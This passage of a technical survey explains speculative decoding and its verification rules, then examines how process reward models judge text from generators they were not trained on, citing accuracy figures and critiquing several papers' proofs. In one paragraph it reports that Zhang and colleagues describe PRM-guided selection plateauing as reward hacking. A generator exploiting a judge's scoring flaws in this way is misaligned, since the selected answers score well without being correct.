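This proof holds however poor the draft model is. The draft model could come from another family, contain far less knowledge than the target or propose tokens at random, and the text would still follow the distribution that the target model produces alone. A mismatch affects only speed. With an acceptance rate of 0.6 at every position, a five-token draft yields about 2.4 tokens per pass of the target, and with 0.9 it yields about 4.7. If every draft token is rejected, each pass yields one token and the drafting time is wasted. Because exact checking preserves the target's distribution, it also removes any advantage the draft model has on questions it would answer better.

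### Keeping the guarantee across vocabularies

The rule compares *p* and *q* for the same token, so the two models must share a vocabulary. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove this requirement and still reproduce the target's distribution.

The simplest fix is to give a token zero probability under any model that lacks it. The proof still holds, but draft tokens missing from the target's vocabulary are always rejected. Timor and colleagues' token-level intersection avoids this by restricting the draft model to shared tokens and rescaling their probabilities. For example, a draft model might give "a", "b" and "c" a probability of one third each, while the target has only "a" and "b" and gives each one half. Rescaling then raises the acceptance rate from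 two thirds to 1. Timor and colleagues prove that this method never lowers the acceptance rate.

Unlike this method, their string-level exact match can use a draft token that the target's tokenizer would split into pieces, because the draft model writes freely and the software retokenizes its text for the target. The target model then samples a token at each position, and the software keeps these samples up to and including the first that differs from the draft. The target samples every output token, so the output distribution doesn't change. But a draft token is now accepted only if the target happens to sample the same one. In the example above, the probability of that is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.34, compared with 0.6 under the standard rule. Even a draft model identical to the target would match it only 46% of the time. The disadvantage disappears at temperature zero, where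 each model always picks its most probable token.

A third algorithm, string-level rejection sampling, applies the standard rule to strings and so accepts more of the draft. It needs the probability that the draft model's text begins with a given target token, summed over every way the draft model could spell that token. Qwen2-7B-Instruct's vocabulary has 14 ways to spell "hello", and adding up their probabilities takes 16 passes of the draft model. Some tokens have 65,536 spellings. The method is therefore practical only for draft models with very short tokens, such as single bytes.

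Converting text to tokens and back can also alter it, because some tokenizers merge spaces, remove accents or lowercase capitals. Timor and colleagues found that this substantially reduced acceptance in string-level matching. Their software now looks for the longest overlap between the old and new token sequences and continues from there.

Their measurements, averaged over 30 prompts for each entry, include both large gains and losses. These are some of the times per token for drafts from a different family:

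| Target model and task | Draft model | Target alone | With draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 13B, code | Tiny StarCoder | 132.4 ms | 45.5 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, long documents | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 108.1 ms | 53.3 ms |
| Gemma 2 9B, news summaries | Vicuna 68M | 36.6 ms | 26.6 ms |
| Mixtral 8x22B, long documents | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 118.0 ms | 119.7 ms |
| Llama 3.1 8B, news summaries | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 37.8 ms | 53.6 ms |

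The Llama and Qwen pair took about 53 ms per token on both tasks. This doubled the speed on long documents, where Llama alone was slow, but slowed news summaries. A draft model from Llama's own family, Llama 3.2 1B, took 32 ms on each. But a related draft model isn't always the better choice. For Gemma's news summaries, a 2B Gemma draft took 39.0 ms, longer than using no draft, probably because it is about 30 times the size of the unrelated draft, Vicuna 68M. Vicuna's vocabulary covers only 12% of Gemma's but contains 99% of the distinct tokens in a sample of the prompts. Hou and colleagues found the same gap between vocabulary counts and actual text in distillation.

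### An alignment that may not be lossless

*TokenTiming* (Xiao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the standard acceptance test but obtains the draft probabilities differently. It retokenizes the draft text with the target's tokenizer and pairs the tokens in the two sequences so that their spellings differ as little as possible. Each target token gets its *q* from the draft token it is paired with. Unlike character overlap, this method doesn't divide probabilities among tokens.

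In tests on 25 pairs of models, TokenTiming ran at 1.02 to 1.57 times the speed of the target alone. Token-level intersection ran at 0.76 to 1.37 times that speed and was faster than TokenTiming on only two pairs. The 1.57 came from two Qwen3 models with identical vocabularies, but Qwen3-32B reached 1.52 with OPT-350M, an older model from Meta with a very different vocabulary, compared with 1.10 under token-level intersection. These figures exclude about 15% of samples, in which the text fell into repetitive loops that are easy to draft and would have inflated the speeds.

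Xiao and colleagues' argument doesn't establish their claim that TokenTiming is lossless. The acceptance rule needs the actual probability that the draft model proposes a token. If the draft model writes "Scal" with probability 13.5% and then "ing" with 90%, it writes "Scaling" about 12% of the time. When the target has "Scaling" as one token, TokenTiming uses 90%, the probability of "ing" alone, instead of 12%. If the target gives "Scaling" a probability of 45%, the correct rule would always accept it, but TokenTiming accepts it half the time. Xiao and colleagues justify the substitution by assuming that the draft model approximates the target, which may not be true of a mismatched pair.

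The published algorithm also draws each replacement from the target's full distribution. The accepted tokens are already skewed toward the draft's distribution, and only a redraw from the positive part of *p* − *q* corrects this. In the three-word example, the output would be 0.44 "big", 0.42 "large" and 0.14 "huge", instead of the target's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The paper's summary of standard speculative decoding mentions an adjusted distribution, so the software may differ from the printed algorithm. The experiments measured speed, acceptance and repetition, none of which would reveal this shift in probabilities.

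### Good text that exact checking rejects

In the three-word example, every rejection falls on "large", which may be just as good as "big". *Judge Decoding* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and colleagues, January 2025) tested how much good text exact checking discards. GPT-4o, a far stronger model than any practical draft model, answered questions on conversation, grade-school mathematics and coding. Llama 3.1 405B, always choosing its most probable token, accepted on average only about two tokens of these answers before the first rejection. Human-written Wikipedia summaries also met frequent rejections. When the 405B model drafted for Llama 3.1 8B, the 8B model accepted slightly fewer tokens than the 405B model did with the roles reversed. Acceptance thus measures how closely two models agree on wording, so a better draft model may score no higher.

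Bachmann and colleagues therefore added a second check that looks for mistakes. They had noticed that Llama 405B, when forced to begin with "The capital of France is Berlin", went on to correct itself. This suggested that the model's internal state after reading a wrong token already contains a sign of the error. They trained a single linear layer, with 16,400 parameters, to read that state and predict whether the token is correct. The training data came from 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer from one of several models, and the researchers marked the mistakes by hand. Training took less than an hour and a half and left the target model unchanged. During generation, the software accepts a draft token if either the standard check or the new layer passes it.

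With Llama 8B as the draft and Llama 405B as the target, the average number of tokens accepted at a time rose from 6.3 to 19.7. In optimized software, speed rose from 58.7 to 129.3 tokens per second, which is 3.9 times the speed of the 405B model alone. Accuracy stayed close to the target's on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. This accuracy depended on the trained layer, since a simpler rule that accepts any of the target's five most probable tokens lost most of the target's advantage over the draft model.

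The method gives up the guarantee on the output distribution, as Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge. Replacement tokens still come from the target model, but accepted tokens may be ones it would rarely write. If the trained layer accepted all three words in the example, the output would have the draft's probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. That is harmless if the words are synonyms, but not if one is a wrong digit. When the researchers removed all coding examples from the layer's training data, accuracy on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell from 86.6% to 80.4%, compared with 71.3% for the draft model alone. The layer was accepting faulty code, an error that exact checking would have prevented regardless of the layer's training.

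### A process reward model as the check

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, replace the comparison of probabilities with a PRM. The draft model writes one step of a solution, up to a blank line, and the PRM scores it between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, usually 0.7, the step stands. Otherwise the target model writes the step instead, and nothing checks the replacement. The resulting distribution of steps is a mixture:

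$$P(y) = \omega(y)\,P_{\text{draft}}(y) + \nu\,P_{\text{target}}(y)$$

Here ω(*y*) is 1 if the PRM accepts step *y* and 0 if it doesn't, and ν is the share of draft steps it rejects. Liao and colleagues prove that, for a given share of target calls, a sharp threshold yields the highest average PRM score. They also prove that the mixture's average score is at least as high as the draft's if the target's is. Both results concern the PRM's score, and neither guarantees that the steps are correct or that the mixture does as well as the target.

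The PRM's errors directly affect the accuracy of this mixture. Suppose that, at a given point in a solution, the draft model's next step is right 50% of the time and the target's 80%. Out of 100 draft steps, a PRM that accepts 80% of right steps and 40% of wrong ones would keep 40 right and 20 wrong. The target would rewrite the other 40 and get 32 right, for a total of 72, compared with 80 if it had written all 100. If the PRM accepted only 10% of wrong steps, it would keep 40 right and 5 wrong, the target would get 44 of the remaining 55 right, and the total would be 84. The mixture beats the target only if the PRM's precision on the draft's steps (67% in the first case and 89% in the second) exceeds the target's own accuracy.

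The precision was apparently high enough with models from the Qwen2.5-Math series. A 7B draft, a 72B target and a 7B PRM from Skywork averaged 72.7% on six benchmarks at the 0.7 threshold, compared with 71.8% for the target alone. On MATH-500 they scored 88.0%, compared with the target's 85.6%, and used nearly 4.4 times less computation. With a 1.5B draft and a 7B target, the draft solved 48% of the MATH-500 questions without help from the target. Standard speculative decoding should reproduce the target's results, but it averaged slightly less with the larger pair, at 71.1%, which Liao and colleagues attribute to rounding errors.

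The reward-guided method can also benefit from a draft model that is better than the target. With general-purpose Qwen2.5 models on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a majority vote over 16 answers from the 1.5B draft scored 67.2%, compared with 57.4% for the 7B target. Exact checking scored 56.2%, while the reward-guided method with a 1.5B PRM scored 71.6%.

The same freedom lowered accuracy on other tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, the target alone scored 28.8%, while the same general-purpose pair with the 7B PRM scored 20.2%, a loss of 17 questions. With the smaller PRM, the pair scored 31.3%, so using a larger judge did not prevent the loss here.

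Liao and colleagues found no suitable process reward model (PRM) for open-ended instructions, so they scored each step with an ordinary reward model. The Llama draft model won 7.1% of comparisons against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, the target model won 24.5%, and the combination won 18.9%. The researchers had barely tuned the threshold, and the draft model wrote 65% of the tokens without the target's intervention. A stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap between the combination and the target, but it would have required more target calls.

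### Calling the target only when it would do better

A low score for a draft step doesn't mean that the target model would write a better step. *Arbitrage* (Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues, December 2025) examined the steps that a fixed threshold sends to the target. The target's replacement received a higher PRM score only about 40% of the time, so the other 60% of these calls brought no gain. In some cases, the draft step was correct and the PRM had underrated it. In one MATH-500 solution, the target rewrote two correct steps in almost the same words. In other cases, the problem was so hard that both models made the same mistake.

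The ideal rule would compare the two steps and use the target's only if its score is higher by some margin:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{target}} - s_{\text{draft}} > \tau$$

But this requires running the target at every step, which speculative decoding is meant to avoid. Maheswaran and colleagues trained a 1.5B model, the router, to predict from the draft step and the preceding text whether the target's step would score higher. To create the training data, they had both models continue the same partial solutions to problems drawn from a set of 30,000, then scored both continuations with a PRM. During generation, the target runs only if the router's predicted probability of an improvement exceeds a threshold.

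On MATH-500, the method was up to 1.62 times as fast as the fixed threshold at comparable accuracy, with a compressed Llama 8B as the draft and the full version as the target. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, it was up to 1.97 times as fast with a 1B draft and an 8B target. The router's predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.15 with the actual differences in score, though it classified roughly 70% of steps correctly. Evidently the fixed threshold made so many unnecessary calls that even weak predictions could avoid a good share of them.

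Arbitrage doesn't restore the guarantee on the output distribution. Maheswaran and colleagues prove that the ideal rule gives the highest total PRM score for a given number of target calls, if choices at one step don't affect the scores of later ones. In a chain of reasoning they usually do affect them, and the proof doesn't cover the router, which only approximates the rule. Like the fixed threshold, Arbitrage depends on the PRM. If the PRM overrates a certain kind of wrong step, it is labeled in the training data as not worth replacing and the router learns to keep it, so the PRM's errors can affect the answers even though the PRM no longer runs during generation. The reported gains have support independent of the PRM, since accuracy is measured on final answers.

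### Replacing the PRM with the models' own signals

A PRM can pass even a simple arithmetic error. In an example from *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026), the draft model added 175 diamonds, 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and got 535 instead of 595. The PRM gave the wrong sum a score of 0.9615, almost the same as the 0.9621 it gave the preceding correct steps. With a threshold of 0.7, the wrong sum stays in the solution and is never passed to the target model for correction.

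SpecGuard, published in April 2026, does not use a process reward model (PRM). The draft model writes 16 versions of the next step, and a small text-comparison model picks the one most similar to the rest. The software then computes two scores from the language model's processing. One is the log-probability of the least probable token in the step, so a single doubtful token can cause the whole step to be rejected. The other is the lowest share of attention that any token in the step gives to the question and the earlier steps. Attention is the weight the model gives to other tokens as it processes text. The software rescales both scores, averages them with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and accepts the step if the result is at least 0.7. Otherwise, the target model writes 16 versions, and the software picks among them in the same way.

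With a 1.5B draft and a 7B target from the Qwen2.5-Math series, SpecGuard scored 85.4% on MATH-500, compared with 83.0% for the target alone and 82.4% for the reward-guided method. Purohit and colleagues also report that it took up to 11% less time than the reward-guided method. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from sampling 16 versions of each step. With one version per step, SpecGuard scored 83.6%, and a majority vote over the target's own answers reached 84.9%, though with more computation. On the treasure question, SpecGuard did reach 595.

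SpecGuard also doesn't preserve the target's distribution, and it offers only a weak guarantee instead. Purohit and colleagues assume that each signal passes correct steps with high probability and that the combined check rejects most wrong ones, and they derive a lower bound on the probability that all accepted steps are correct. But they don't measure these error rates, and the derivation treats the true-positive rate as if it were precision. Even if the derivation were valid, the bound would shrink quickly as solutions get longer. If the assumed error rates for correct steps add up to 5%, the bound is at most 40% for a solution of 18 steps, the average that Liao and colleagues report for MATH-500.

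It is also unclear how much the target model takes part in the check. The paper's compute analysis counts a target-model pass only after a rejection, which implies that both signals come from the draft model. If so, the draft model is checking its own output, and a wrong step can pass if the model generated it with high confidence while attending to the right parts of the question.

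## Scoring text from a generator the judge was not trained on

A process reward model (PRM) learns from solutions from particular models, but developers often use it to score text from a different generator. Researchers call this distribution mismatch. In Liao and colleagues' speculative decoding experiments, for example, the PRM accepted or rejected steps from Qwen2.5-Math models, but Skywork had trained it on solutions from Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math models.

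### How a change of generator causes errors

A PRM may misjudge an unfamiliar style, and it may also have learned from labels that are wrong for the new generator because of how they were produced. Paying people to label every step is expensive, so developers usually use Monte Carlo labeling. A model continues each partial solution several times, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer.

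Like the value in controlled decoding, this label depends on which model writes the continuations. If a strong model succeeds in 14 of 16 attempts, the label is 0.875. A weaker generator might succeed in only 6 of 16 attempts from the same point, so a PRM that had learned its labels perfectly would still overestimate that generator's chances by 0.5. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error accordingly:

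$$r(c)-q_{\text{new}}(c)=\underbrace{r(c)-q_{\text{label}}(c)}_{\text{judge's own error}}+\underbrace{q_{\text{label}}(c)-q_{\text{new}}(c)}_{\text{change of generator}}$$

Here *c* is a partial solution, *r(c)* is the PRM's score for it, *q*<sub>label</sub> is the chance that the model used to produce the labels would finish it correctly, and *q*<sub>new</sub> is the same chance for the current generator. A weak judge has a large error of its own even if the generator never changes. But the formula doesn't fully separate weakness from mismatch, because the judge's own error also includes errors caused by an unfamiliar style.

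Qiao and colleagues tested their process reward model (PRM) on problems that combine images and text. When the labels came from continuations written by the original models, the PRM's errors centered on zero for familiar kinds of problems but were much larger on a geometry dataset held out of training. The PRM's scores were too high on average, even on familiar problems, when a 2B model wrote the continuations instead.

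An inflated score doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the new generator's chance of success is lower by the same amount for every candidate, the ranking stays the same. A finished solution has no continuation, so its correctness doesn't depend on which model produced the labels.

A judge can also fail on text from the generator it was trained on. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained process reward models (PRMs) with 1B and 3B parameters on solutions from a Mistral model, then used them to choose among the same model's answers to MATH-500. With the 3B PRM, accuracy rose from 38.9% for best-of-16 to 41.9% for best-of-64. With the 1B PRM, it went from 37.0% to 36.3%, a change within the margin of error. Since there was no change of generator, the 1B PRM's failure to benefit from more samples was a weakness of the judge.

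### Seven process reward models and two generators

In February 2025, Liu and colleagues compared seven existing PRMs:

| PRM | Model it started from | Source of its training solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned for math |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned for math |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct |
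| Skywork-PRM-1.5B and 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, same sizes | Llama 2, fine-tuned for math, and Qwen2-Math |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, same sizes | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math |

The two generators in the main comparison were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Neither had generated any of the training solutions, so every pairing involved some mismatch. Liu and colleagues ran best-of-N, beam search and diverse verifier tree search with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. Their baseline was majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer and needs no judge.

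On MATH-500, the Llama generator became much more accurate with larger budgets when a Skywork or Qwen PRM guided the search. Search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs did poorly, even worse than majority voting. The results were similar for the Qwen generator, except that the smaller Skywork PRM also did poorly. On the harder AIME24, larger budgets made it much more likely that at least one candidate was right, but the chosen answers became only moderately more accurate.

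The best method also depended on the PRM. Best-of-N usually beat both kinds of search with the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, while search did better with the Skywork and Qwen PRMs. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that a PRM chooses poorly when it scores text unlike its training data, and that using it to choose at every step is likely to trap the search in a bad line of reasoning.

### Why choosing at every step does more harm

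Suppose the search has a 95% chance of keeping at least one sound partial solution each time it narrows its candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that a sound one remains after ten selections is only about 60%. Best-of-N selects only once, so its errors don't build up.

Search also depends more than best-of-N on the assumption behind the Monte Carlo labels about which model will continue a solution, because it uses the PRM's scores for unfinished solutions to decide which ones the new generator should continue. Best-of-N may still use those scores, for example by ranking solutions by their lowest-scoring step, but they don't affect what the generator writes.

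Scoring many steps can be a problem even in best-of-N. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) proves that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an outcome reward model, which scores the solution as a whole, this error stays below a fixed bound. The proof assumes that errors vary by a minimum amount at each step and aren't too strongly correlated. It doesn't cover search, where errors also affect what the generator writes next.

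A strong generator has less to gain from a judge's guidance at each step. When Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 generators from 0.5B to 72B, search worked better for the small ones and best-of-N for the large ones. The 72B generator did best with best-of-N on easy, medium and hard problems. So when best-of-N beats search, a mismatch between judge and generator is not always the reason.

### A preference for length inherited from training data

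The two RLHFlow PRMs allow a cleaner comparison because both started from the same Llama model and differ mainly in which model wrote their training solutions. The Mistral solutions average 237 tokens, with 47 per step, and the DeepSeek solutions average 333, with 58 per step. With the same generator and budget, search guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM consistently used more tokens, nearly twice as many. The DeepSeek training solutions are only 41% longer, so repeated selection may have amplified a milder preference for longer solutions, though no experiment tested this.

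In one example, the Llama generator had to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With the Mistral-trained PRM, the search took 890 tokens and returned 660, which contains a 6. The PRM gave a score of 0.87 to the step that produced 660. With the DeepSeek-trained PRM, the search took 2,419 tokens, rejected several candidates and reached the correct answer, 2220.

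Liu and colleagues suggest that the PRMs' preference comes from the length of the training solutions. This is plausible, but the DeepSeek solutions may differ from the Mistral ones in more than length, and nobody trained a PRM on shortened versions of them. Steps of different lengths can get very different scores even when the reasoning is equally correct. Two solutions to a problem about bags of coins both reached the correct answer of 203, but one had a final step of 31 tokens that scored 0.68 and the other had a final step of 283 tokens that scored 0.12. Longer searches aren't necessarily more accurate. Searches with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B used more tokens than those with Skywork-PRM-7B for about the same accuracy.

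Training and test solutions can differ in length even when the same model generates both. Lee and colleagues trained generative PRMs on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These PRMs write an assessment of each step before giving a verdict. Another model wrote the example assessments, and the researchers discarded those that disagreed with the existing step labels. This removed many long solutions, so the training solutions were shorter than the test solutions.

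Across the 14 subjects of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, the PRM tended to improve less on majority voting where the length gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.625. Fourteen subjects are a small sample, and they differ in difficulty, so the length gap may not be the cause. Refining the labels and relaxing the filter kept more solutions but didn't substantially reduce the gap or improve the results.

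Generators can also differ in whether they correct themselves. Developers usually train PRMs on the assumption that every step after an error is also wrong. But Lee and colleagues found that 15.3% of the solutions they examined in ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in solutions, contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. PRMs did particularly badly on these solutions, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. A PRM trained this way could therefore systematically underrate a generator that often corrects its own mistakes.

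### Other explanations for the failures

Mismatch can't fully explain the results with Llama and Qwen. The Qwen PRMs were trained only on Qwen solutions, yet they guided the Llama generator well. None of the seven PRMs was trained on Llama 3 text. With the best strategies Liu and colleagues found, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still reached 80.6% on MATH-500, compared with 66.4% for majority voting and 49.8% for a single answer.

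The successful PRMs also all began as Qwen2.5-Math, while the unsuccessful ones mostly began as Mistral or Llama. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may matter, citing an earlier finding that a PRM built on Qwen2.5-Math generalized better than those built on Mistral and Llama. They also found that accuracy after search rose with a PRM's general ability to judge individual steps. That ability can be measured without reference to either generator, which suggests that some of the failures came from weak judges.

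The training data also differed in quality. Qwen's developers used an LLM judge to remove wrong steps that the automatic labels had marked as right, which may explain why the Qwen PRMs' high scores were more trustworthy. In one test on MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest Skywork score gave an accuracy of 83.0% to 85.8%, depending on how the software combined the step scores, while majority voting gave 86.8%. Adding up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer raised Skywork's accuracy to between 86.6% and 87.0%. The Qwen PRM gave between 87.4% and 87.8% under every rule. Summing scores limits the damage from a single overrated solution, although here it added almost nothing to majority voting.

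Some of the scoring errors were basic. In a geometry problem, a PRM gave 0.90 to a step that used the wrong side of a triangle in the definition of sine, and then 0.99 to the resulting wrong answer. In another problem, correct steps in simplifying a square root scored about 0.5. Liu and colleagues found such errors on problems from the MATH dataset, which the PRMs had trained on, and on AIME24, which was unfamiliar to them. Unfamiliar problems therefore don't explain the errors, though they might still occur because the PRMs weren't trained on the generator's output.

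### Earlier evidence from finished solutions

Two studies from December 2024 had already tried PRMs on unfamiliar generators, both using best-of-N. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on GLM-family responses, then used them to choose among answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct as well as GLM4-9B-chat. On mathematics, PRMs generally chose better than outcome reward models with both generators. On GPQA's science questions, the 9B PRM did badly with both, probably because its step labels covered only mathematics.

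Zhang and colleagues tested a PRM trained on a weaker model's solutions on a stronger generator. The PRM was Llama-3.1-8B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which is close to the recipe for RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B. The generator was OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which solved 66.2% of MATH-500 without the PRM. Best-of-4 selection with the PRM raised this to 69.1% and best-of-8 to 70.4%, but best-of-64 stayed at 70.4%.

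Their explanation is underestimation, the reverse of the overestimation that Qiao and colleagues found. When a weak model writes the continuations, it may fail to finish from a correct step because the rest of the problem is too hard for it. The step then gets a low label, even though a stronger generator could finish from there. A PRM trained on such labels will underrate some of the stronger generator's best steps.

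The way developers turn continuations into labels can make this better or worse. Zhang and colleagues' entropy-regularized label is

$$\text{label}=\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(\text{average of } e^{\eta\,\cdot\,\text{outcome}}\right)$$

where the outcome is 1 for a continuation that reaches the correct answer and 0 for one that doesn't. When η is close to zero, the label is the plain success rate. When η is very large, a single success is enough to bring the label close to 1. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed, the plain rate is 0.25, while η = 10, the setting for the DeepSeek data, gives 0.86. Correct steps that the weak model could only occasionally finish thus get much higher labels. With the OpenMath2 generator, best-of-64 scored 68.3% with plain success rates and 70.4% with the new labels.

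That improvement isn't clear evidence that the new labels fix the mismatch, because they also worked better when the PRM scored answers from the model that had supplied its training data. The plateau isn't clear evidence of mismatch either, because accuracy on MATH-500 also rose less between best-of-4 and best-of-64 when the DeepSeek-trained PRM scored DeepSeek's own answers. Zhang and colleagues describe both cases as reward hacking, which can occur without a change of generator.

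More recent results also support transfer when a judge reads finished solutions as a whole. Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of reward models on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solutions and tested them with five generators, including Qwen, Gemma and SmolLM models. A generative outcome model, which writes one assessment of the complete solution, was the most reliable overall. Its advantage held for generators whose text it had not been trained on, but it took about a hundred times as long per solution as a model that returns a score directly.

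### Three generators and one set of training solutions

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of training a PRM, all starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and using the Math-Shepherd data. The table shows the best-of-64 accuracy of three generators on MATH-500 with a PRM trained on standard Monte Carlo labels and with one trained using LCA, the paper's own method.

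| Generator | Single answer | Majority voting | PRM with Monte Carlo labels | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | under 10% | 22.8% | 33.2% | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.6% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.8% | 70.6% | 69.6% | 71.4% |

With Monte Carlo labels, the PRM beat majority voting by 10.4 points for Mistral and 2.2 for Llama, but fell 1.0 point behind it for Qwen. The four other existing methods also fell below majority voting for Qwen, and only LCA stayed above it. A mismatch between the generator and the PRM's training data would produce this pattern, because a model from the Mistral family wrote the Math-Shepherd solutions. But the generators also get stronger down the table, which makes majority voting harder to beat. Separating these explanations would require generators of similar ability from different families. The differences for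 Qwen are also small, since one point on MATH-500 is five questions.

LCA doesn't use continuations at all. It learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right, so its labels don't depend on a weak model's ability to finish. The PRM predicts the probability *p* that the solution contains an error by each step, and the training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

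$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

Steps with a higher predicted error get more weight, on the principle that one bad step spoils a solution. For predictions of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted average is about 0.52 at α = 1, the setting used in the main experiments. A plain average would be 0.37, and the maximum is 0.9. Jia and colleagues found that using the maximum alone made the PRM ignore everything except the final step.

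On ProcessBench, LCA scored 40.2, compared with 27.8 for Monte Carlo labels on the same base model and dataset. The original Math-Shepherd PRM, built on Mistral, scored 31.5. So changing the base model from Mistral to Qwen didn't improve the average, but changing the labels and the training objective did. Unfamiliar text alone is therefore unlikely to explain Math-Shepherd's poor performance in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

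In best-of-64, LCA led Monte Carlo labels by 2.2 points for Mistral, 2.4 for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. LCA looks like a somewhat better judge for all three generators. If it mainly corrected mismatch, its lead should be larger for the less familiar ones.

### Scores that allow for uncertainty

A PRM's score can also take account of how uncertain it is. Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to address both parts of their formula. It attaches several scoring layers to one model, each of which gives its own estimate of the chance of success. To address the judge's own error, a small network learns from held-out data which layers are more reliable for a given partial solution. To address a change of generator, the software then shifts weight toward the lower estimates:

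$$w_m\propto \rho_m\,e^{-r_m/\beta}$$

Here *r*<sub>m</sub> is a layer's score, ρ<sub>m</sub> is its reliability, and a smaller β makes the shift stronger. If three equally reliable layers have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their average is 0.7, but the final score with β = 0.2 is about 0.58.

With InternVL3-8B as the generator, best-of-16 accuracy on four benchmarks of problems with images averaged 56.5% with BayesianPRM and 55.0% with a standard PRM, while majority voting averaged 54.3%. Removing the reliability weights lowered BayesianPRM's average by about 0.6 points, and removing the shift toward lower estimates lowered it by about 0.8. BayesianPRM also reduced overestimation, measured as the average squared excess of the score over the actual success rate, by 24%.

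However, the shift doesn't use any information about the generator. It lowers a score when the layers disagree. If the layers have learned the same inflated labels and all give 0.7, the score stays at 0.7. The method may therefore be correcting the judge's own uncertainty twice. The best-of-16 tests don't resolve this, because they didn't include the 2B generator for which the researchers had shown overestimation.

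More accurate probabilities also don't guarantee better choices, because best-of-N depends only on how the answers are ranked. BetaPRM, an earlier method, predicts a range of success rates instead of a single number. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, it had a larger average error than the standard PRM but chose better answers, with a best-of-16 average of 55.7%.

Accurate probabilities matter more when the software uses them to decide how many answers to sample. QR-PRM, another earlier method, draws enough samples to reach a target chance of at least one correct answer. With a target of 95% and a predicted success rate of 0.5, it draws five samples. If the true rate is 0.2, five samples have only a 67% chance of including a correct answer, and reaching the target would take 14.

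QR-PRM retrains the PRM for the new generator. The generator first writes solutions to a set of calibration problems and continues each partial solution several times. Developers then train the PRM to predict low, middle and high estimates of this generator's success rate, and use the low estimate to set the number of samples. They have to repeat this for every new generator, which requires some of the work that reusing an existing judge was meant to avoid.

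## Training a generator with a reward model of another lineage

A reward model can choose well among an unfamiliar generator's answers, as some PRMs did, and still train that generator badly. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and only once, while reinforcement learning uses the scores throughout training and also depends on the size of the differences between them. Malik and colleagues tested the same reward models in both roles in RewardBench 2 and got nearly opposite results.

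### A benchmark that predicts best-of-N

RewardBench 2 has nearly 1,900 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. On most prompts, a reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones and gets credit only if the good one scores highest, so random scoring would get 25%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased queries from real users, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them.

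To test whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it selects answers, the researchers had one generator write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The generator was Tülu 3 8B SFT, the checkpoint taken after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the first stage of Tülu's post-training. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answers it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

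That figure is high partly because the 113 reward models ranged from very weak to very strong. The figure is also for only one generator. Malik and colleagues tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but those models got so many of their 16 answers right that the results were of little use for judging the reward models.

### The same reward models in PPO

The researchers then used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Tülu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3. The table shows ten of the 17 runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

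| Reward model started from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
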